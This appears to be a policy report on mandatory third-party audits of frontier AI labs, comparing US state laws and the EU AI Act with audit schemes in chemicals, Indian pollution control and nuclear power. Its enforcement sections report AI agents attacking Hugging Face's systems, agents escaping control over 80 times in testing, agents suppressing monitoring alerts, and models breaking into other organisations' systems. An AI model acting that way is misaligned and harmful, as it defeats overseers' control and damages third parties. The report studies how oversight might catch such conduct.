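| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500M in revenue | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois | AI auditors | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties generally above 10²⁵ operations |
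| What an outsider checks | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Code signatories promise outside model tests; the Commission can investigate |
| Access to training records | If reasonably necessary for the audit | No routine access | No routine access | No new access | The Commission can demand documents and seek access to source code |
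| Who picks and pays the auditor | The lab | No auditor | No auditor | The lab, if it wants an audit | The lab for tests under the code; the Commission for its own experts |
| Who sees the results | The public and the state, with redactions | The public sees the lab's own reports | The public sees the lab's own reports | The lab receives the audit report | Mainly the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1M, then $3M per later violation | $1M per violation | $1M, then $3M per later violation | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
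| Start | Audits from 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Criteria by January 2028, register by January 2029 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The three state disclosure laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping human control.

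Many of these harms would fall on people with no connection to the lab, and labs have the least incentive to check for harms of that kind. But the definition leaves out many training faults. It covers a grader that rewards cheating only if the cheating could lead to disaster, and it would probably not cover a secret loyalty that slightly tilted a model's advice to officials.

### Audit clauses that didn't survive

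California came close to requiring audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for reasons that had little to do with audits. He argued that it judged models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

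SB 53 followed in 2025. One draft required audits starting in 2030. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose that date to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The law Newsom signed does not require audits. Late amendments also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

New York's law changed in much the same way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the outside audit in earlier drafts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

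After these defeats, Anthropic let METR review its sabotage report in 2025, and four labs joined METR's assessment in early 2026. This suggests that the threat of legislation was not the main reason for voluntary checks, since labs would then have been expected to offer less access. But the threat never disappeared, because legislators elsewhere kept proposing audits.

### What an Illinois auditor can see

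Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law requires each covered lab to hire a third party every year to check its compliance and assess its internal controls.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a lab to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The engrossed text, which predates the bill's final passage, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the lab tests for dangerous capabilities and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. That text sets no minimum standard for most of these subjects, so a lab could follow a weak framework and still receive a clean audit report.

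An auditor's access to the training pipeline also depends on the framework, because the lab has to provide only what is "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If a lab commits in its framework to scanning every reinforcement learning task for rewards that encourage a model to seek power, an auditor could ask for the results. If the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, as one of Anthropic's did, the auditor could ask what the staff did about them. A lab whose framework never mentions graders could argue that the auditor doesn't need to see the grader code. The auditor might reply that nobody can judge the risk of a model evading oversight without knowing what its training rewarded, and a court might have to settle the dispute.

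A lab may also restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to read material on its premises, and impose confidentiality. It has good reasons to protect its secrets, but a ban on notes would make some checks much harder. For example, the Hugging Face investigators worked out how many transcripts were missing by comparing two large sets of records, which would be very hard to do from memory.

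Auditors may also struggle to get candid answers from staff. The text protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company, but it doesn't mention reports to the outside auditor. An engineer who remembers the three dismissals at OpenAI might hesitate to volunteer information in an interview, although other whistleblower laws could still apply.

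#### Independence and publication

The lab chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The engrossed text doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if the phrase means owning shares, but probably not if it includes expected profits from a joint business.

The audit report must state whether the lab "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and describe what the auditor reviewed. If an auditor looked only at policies and interview notes, readers could tell from that description that the auditor had not checked the training data.

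The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe in general terms what it removed and why. State officials also receive a redacted copy. METR, a voluntary evaluator, can say publicly that Anthropic's redactions are excessive, but the Illinois text gives auditors no such right, and a confidentiality agreement might forbid it.

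The law has no automatic consequence for a bad report. The lab can go on training and selling its models while the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, decides whether to sue. The engrossed text also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a lab that hired its auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

### Rules for auditors in California

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law expressly doesn't require developers to be audited. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark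 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework the first in the nation.

Labs have a modest legal reason to want an audit. If someone sues a lab over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A lab that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit to strengthen its defence. It would have reason to choose a respected auditor, but not necessarily one likely to find hidden faults.

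AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. Its independence rules are broader than those in the Illinois text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor must turn down a client if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Accenture would have more trouble meeting this test than the Illinois one if it audited Anthropic, because the two companies have a business relationship.

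The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in a 2025 analysis that the register would help the state identify reliable auditors if a later law required audits. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed the bill. The timing is awkward because Illinois labs must start hiring auditors a year before California's register has to exist. Virginia is at an even earlier stage, with a new law that requires officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work (DLA Piper, 2026).

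### The Commission as inspector

The EU's AI Act instead lets the regulator investigate for itself. The Act generally presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the training process and data, and give it to the Commission on request.

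Companies that sign the code of practice promise to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. Because experienced evaluators are scarce, the second exception could become important. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

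These tests concern the model, and the code doesn't give the evaluators a general right to inspect graders and rollouts. The Commission has stronger powers under the Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It can request access through the company's API or other technical means, including source code.

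On paper, this reaches further into training than the Illinois audit, since it doesn't depend on what the company promised in its framework. But the Commission has to decide to investigate, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year. A fault with no outward sign might never prompt an investigation.

### Proposals for a federal audit

In June 2026, two days after the executive order that kept government testing voluntary, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have been audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI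 Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that private verification organisations certified by CAISI would have carried out the audits.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, contains the draft's audit requirements, along with incident reporting and risk-management duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

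Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of licensed verification, considers the bill the most complete federal plan for it so far. Labs and verifiers would be held to the same standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

This test would be more demanding than the Illinois audit, which a lab with a weak framework could pass by following it. A federal verifier would have to judge whether the lab's safeguards were good enough. Cotra's objection, that there are no settled methods for measuring some of these risks, therefore applies more strongly here. Licensed verifiers might also compete for labs' business by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence should discourage this, but only if officials can recognise a poor audit before a disaster exposes it. Fathom itself wants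 the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Other federal proposals include Anthropic's draft bill, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and the American AI Security Act. Anthropic's June proposal to pay evaluators from government or pooled funds could correct a weakness in the Illinois law, which has each lab pay its own auditor.

The November 2026 elections left the sponsors little time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

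### Why a lab might ask for a mandate

Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, sees support for third-party auditing among large AI developers and safety advocates. Labs have several selfish reasons to support auditing.

A mandate would bind the lab's rivals. In the earlier example of two labs in a race, both did better under a shared rule than when each decided alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted evaluators, so a law could impose costs on their competitors that the two labs already partly bear. Audits would also take a larger share of revenue from smaller competitors. A $15 million audit would take 3% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.04% at one earning $40 billion. The revenue threshold exempts the smallest companies.

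Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, may be worth even more to a lab. Levi and colleagues note that labs must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York but within 15 days in California. One national deadline would be simpler. A company might also accept federal audits in return for protection from stricter future state rules.

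The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena reports it would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal law meant to open labs to outside examination could therefore reduce what the public learns about training.

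Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Critics saw little difference between federalising the state laws and eliminating them. Their concern is reasonable, especially about timing, because pre-emption can take effect as soon as a law is signed, but the government needs time to license verifiers. If a three-year freeze began in January 2027 and federal audits took two years to organise, Illinois would lose its 2028 audits and nothing would replace them until 2029.

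Supporters of pre-emption argue that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. The engrossed text of Illinois's law partly addresses this by letting a lab comply with a federal law instead, provided that the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Congress could therefore reduce duplication by passing such a law, without overriding the states, but labs could still face stricter state laws in future.

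Earlier attempts to pre-empt state AI laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a ban to a defence bill also failed. The 2026 draft offered federal safety duties in return for pre-emption. Labs that want pre-emption may need to accept audits to get it, so their support for an audit mandate doesn't prove they would welcome a strict one.

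### Enforcement so far

No frontier developer has yet undergone an audit under the laws in the table, because the Illinois requirement hasn't begun. No regulator has announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws either, although governments have fined some of these companies under privacy and competition law.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and has since sent its first binding requests for information. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but the company can be fined for refusing to answer or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. METR had no such power in its 2025 review of Anthropic and had to take many of the company's answers on trust. The Commission still can't be sure that it has seen every relevant record, because it can ask only for those it knows or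 suspects exist.

Reuters reported on 30 September that a US Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its privacy settlements have often required companies to undergo outside assessments for many years, so a lab could be required to undergo audits even if Congress never passed an audit law. The agency may also close an investigation without bringing a case.

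#### California's suit against OpenAI

The most forceful action so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The case doesn't rest on an audit requirement. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state makes two claims. The first concerns OpenAI's safety statements and its agents' access to other organisations' systems, and relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

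Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed testing environment without proper oversight. Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

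OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. The complaint about being singled out has some substance, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. But that doesn't show whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate or its public statements were true. No court has ruled on either question.

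The state has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Besides the incidents the company reported, Bonta cites its October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. In the model of a lab's incentives, this is part of D, the harm to a lab from a published finding. Other labs may decide to publish less. However, Bonta also blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for hiding the full extent of the problem, so silence might not have protected it either. His office served an investigative subpoena in October, which let it demand information without an audit law.

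SB 53 was already in force in July, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Most incidents that labs must report under the state laws involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was reported hurt in the attack. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably depend on whether the attack met that description. This question does not arise under California's older, broader laws.

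### What the fines can deter

A fine deters a lab only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the cost of complying (the earlier condition p·F > c). Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is too small to deter a lab from skipping a $15 million audit. The maximum is higher for later violations, but still too low. If a lab refused every year for five years and the state won the maximum for one violation each time, the fines would total $13 million, while five audits would have cost $75 million.

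The $1 million Illinois fine is about 13 minutes' revenue for a lab that earns $40 billion a year, but it could still deter a lab from refusing a cheap audit. If an auditor charged $400,000 to compare a framework with company documents, and staff time cost another $200,000, the lab would save money by complying as long as it thought a fine was more than 60% likely. A lab could plausibly think so, because refusal is easy to detect. The fine is therefore better suited to enforcing a light review of documents than the long inspection of training records that might find a hidden fault.

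The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for the same $40 billion company. A duty that cost $15 million to obey would be worth obeying if the chance of the maximum fine for ignoring it were above 1.25%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a fine a tenth that size would still make obeying worthwhile if the chance of it were above 12.5%.

The EU can fine a lab that withholds information from the Commission, blocks an evaluation or breaches its other duties under the Act, but the Act doesn't require an annual outside audit. Only one of these laws requires an audit, and its fine would matter little to a large lab.

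Most labs would probably obey the Illinois law anyway. Open refusal would embarrass a company that advertises its concern for safety, and Ayres and Braithwaite found that managers often comply with a law because it is the law. The fine's small size matters more when a lab hires an auditor but withholds a damaging record, because the lab may not be caught and would pay little if it were.

### Court orders, market bans and false statements

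The penalties in California's suit could also be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and two OpenAI entities are defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted one violation for each person who saw a misleading statement.

The other remedies could be a heavier burden on OpenAI. California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A judge could, for example, forbid certain tests until OpenAI had better isolation and monitoring, and disobeying could put the company in contempt of court. Such an order could address the fault directly, whereas a company can pay a fine and carry on. But judges aren't specialists in AI training, and a contested case might take years, by which time OpenAI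 could have replaced the models and testing methods.

Regulators can also threaten a lab's access to a market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company with $40 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it $8 billion, several times the maximum fine. The Commission would be reluctant to use this power over a missing document, because European customers would lose the product too. The threat is more believable when a model is clearly dangerous.

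Under the Illinois and New York laws, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. But the engrossed Illinois text sets the penalty for failing to file at only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The statement mostly lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so a lab has little reason to withhold it.

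#### When a voluntary promise has legal force

Disclosure laws can also make some voluntary promises enforceable. In all three states, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own safety framework. But a promise is enforceable only while it remains in the framework. The engrossed Illinois text lets a lab change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a law wouldn't stop a lab from openly dropping a pledge to pause before the pledge forces it to stop, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

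The three state laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition can cover claims a developer makes voluntarily in a blog post or an interview. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) puts California's penalty at up to $1 million per violation.

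A broken promise isn't always a false statement, though. If a chief executive sincerely promises evaluators full access in September and the company offers less in November, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the promise was false when it was made. A lab is much more exposed legally if it claims to monitor all its internal agents while its own records show that it monitors 80%. An outside evaluator who finds those records may give a regulator the evidence for a case, even if no law required the evaluation.

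A lab can reduce this risk by making its claims true or by making them vaguer. "We monitor our agents" is harder to disprove than "we monitor all our agents", but customers and auditors learn much less from it.

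## Evidence from other industries and earlier audit laws

Other industries have a much longer record of outside checks than frontier labs do. American chemical companies have run a voluntary safety programme since the late 1980s, an Indian state has required pollution audits since 1996, and American nuclear operators have inspected one another since shortly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. More recently, New York City and the European Union have required audits of algorithms and online platforms.

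### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

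King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. Members promised to keep reducing waste but decided for themselves how much to cut and where, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The trade association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any when the study was published in 2000.

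King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using a federal database of toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each of 3,606 plants with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. The study found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in one analysis, and the difference was not statistically significant in another that controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

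The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have advertised great progress since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably contributed little to it. King and Lenox note, however, that the programme may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing attention to them.

This kind of comparison can mislead if the companies that join would have performed differently anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that didn't directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure doesn't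 directly change a Dow plant in Louisiana. If many plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more when their owners have these outside reasons to join, membership itself is probably responsible. The method fails if engineers in New Jersey teach the Louisiana plant what they learned.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimate that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase in only some versions of the analysis, in which membership raised air pollution per worker by 7% to 9%. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the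 evidence that it increased pollution.

### Accidents and the companies' own interests

The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

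The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to what a company gained from reducing each and what it had to spend. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers have their own reasons to follow safety procedures. Many of the toxic pollutants were unregulated, so cutting them didn't necessarily earn a company anything. Preventing accidents also cost less because it depended largely on the attention of senior managers, who had to sign safety reports and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required new equipment.

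This is the pattern that the theory of private interest predicts, but the accident result is fragile:

- The plants had only 304 such accidents in 14 years, and the estimated effect is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.
- Members' plants actually had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only because the statistical model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme.
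- The programme supposedly prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants a year of the kinds most closely related to its codes, nearly twice its estimated effect on all accidents. That can't be literally true, because the total for all accidents includes those kinds.
- A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

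Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that non-members later caught up.

Even if the difference between accidents and pollution is real, it can't show that companies acted because they bore the harm themselves. Accidents were both more damaging to the company and cheaper to prevent. In the payoff model of a lab's decision, these correspond to a larger private loss, l, and a lower cost, c, and either could explain the difference.

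### What outside certification added

Responsible Care is also a test of adding outside checks to a voluntary programme. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 participating sites and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and that only 17% of those, about 19 sites, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996 and made independent third-party certification compulsory from 2005.

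Making third-party certification compulsory had no measurable effect on members' emissions or accidents, relative to those of non-members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the requirement took effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

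These results don't fit easily with Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which says that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. A plausible explanation is that the certifiers checked management practices, and a plant can have good procedures and still pollute. An AI audit could have the same weakness if it checks only whether a lab followed its own safety framework, which is most of what Illinois will require.

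The incentives probably apply to AI training too. A lab has good reason to fix a grader that spoils its coding product, much as a chemical company has good reason to prevent explosions. A secret loyalty in a model is more like an unregulated pollutant, because outsiders suffer most of the harm.

Federal law required plants above a certain size to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so researchers could discover that the programme wasn't reducing pollution. No law requires AI labs to report how often their graders reward cheating, and misalignment has no unit comparable to a pound of arsenic. A voluntary programme for AI labs could therefore fail, as Responsible Care did on pollution, without anyone being able to prove it.

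### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Many auditors were presumably saving money by skipping some measurements.

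The regulator rarely used the reports, which was part of the reason manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished. The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the regulator to put the data to "meaningful use" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016).

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

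- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew about these re-checks but not where they would happen.
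- In the second year, auditors earned bonuses for accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the re-checks received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The changes were meant to reinforce one another. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor could still accept a bribe. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even with re-checks, if auditors weren't assigned at random. And if the fee didn't cover the laboratory work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have had to skimp on it.

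Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The first two rows of the table cover airborne particles, and "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
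| Independent readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't have come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

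In a survey about six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants, so owners had reason to fear an accurate report.

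The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Most of the plants made textiles, and in each year roughly three in ten filed no audit at all. More importantly, every plant was already required to have an audit, so the experiment compares a well-designed mandate with a badly designed one and can't show whether either would work better than voluntary checks.

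3ie, which helped fund the research, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its rules in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee.

Auditors of AI labs will face much the same conflict of interest under Illinois's law, because labs will choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarati plants did. Anthropic's proposed pooled fund would resemble Gujarat's central payment. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier lab, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

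Re-checks would work for some AI audits. A second team could run the same test on the same checkpoint, or count how many training runs were missing from the lab's list. A checkpoint is easier to re-check than a chimney because it doesn't change between visits. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is scheming, so two competent teams could honestly disagree. A bonus for matching the second team's verdict would then reward evaluators for guessing what others will conclude, and might discourage the one evaluator who had noticed something new.

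### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every nuclear operator in the United States, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. By the end of the year, the operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn one another's at private meetings, and the industry's insurer takes them into account.

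In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had greatly improved safety. He gives much of the credit to peer pressure but shows its limits. INPO spent years pressing the Philadelphia Electric Company to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then criticised the company's management directly to its board, and senior executives left.

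According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its own assessments to the NRC, and one of the inspections that followed ended in a shutdown order. They use Rees's phrase for the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and Responsible Care had no equivalent. King and Lenox add that INPO also had the advantages of dealing with fewer companies and of regulation that limited economic competition between them.

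Rees's conclusion is harder to test than the findings on Responsible Care. Every US nuclear operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there were no similar American plants outside it to compare them with. The average reactor went from several emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s, but the NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also have contributed.

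Later evidence is mixed. From the late 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with others and found no sign that safety had deteriorated after the sales. Competition may be less of a threat to safety than King and Lenox's comparison suggests, at least where a strong regulator remains. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had continued for years despite INPO's evaluations and the NRC's inspections.

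AI labs are also hostages of each other to some extent, since a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. They are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room. But the labs compete much more directly than electricity companies with separate territories did, and an engineer from a rival lab who inspected training data could take home valuable secrets. A more serious difference is that American labs have no regulator like the NRC, which licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down. An AI version of INPO would therefore have no comparable regulator to turn to when a lab ignored it.

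Nuclear inspectors also have better measures of danger. They can track emergency shutdowns, safety equipment failures and workers' radiation exposure long before an accident. Labs could count some comparable warning signs, such as agents getting around a network filter, but there is no established way to use those counts to estimate how close a model is to causing a catastrophe.

### New York City's hiring law

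A law can require audits without producing many. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

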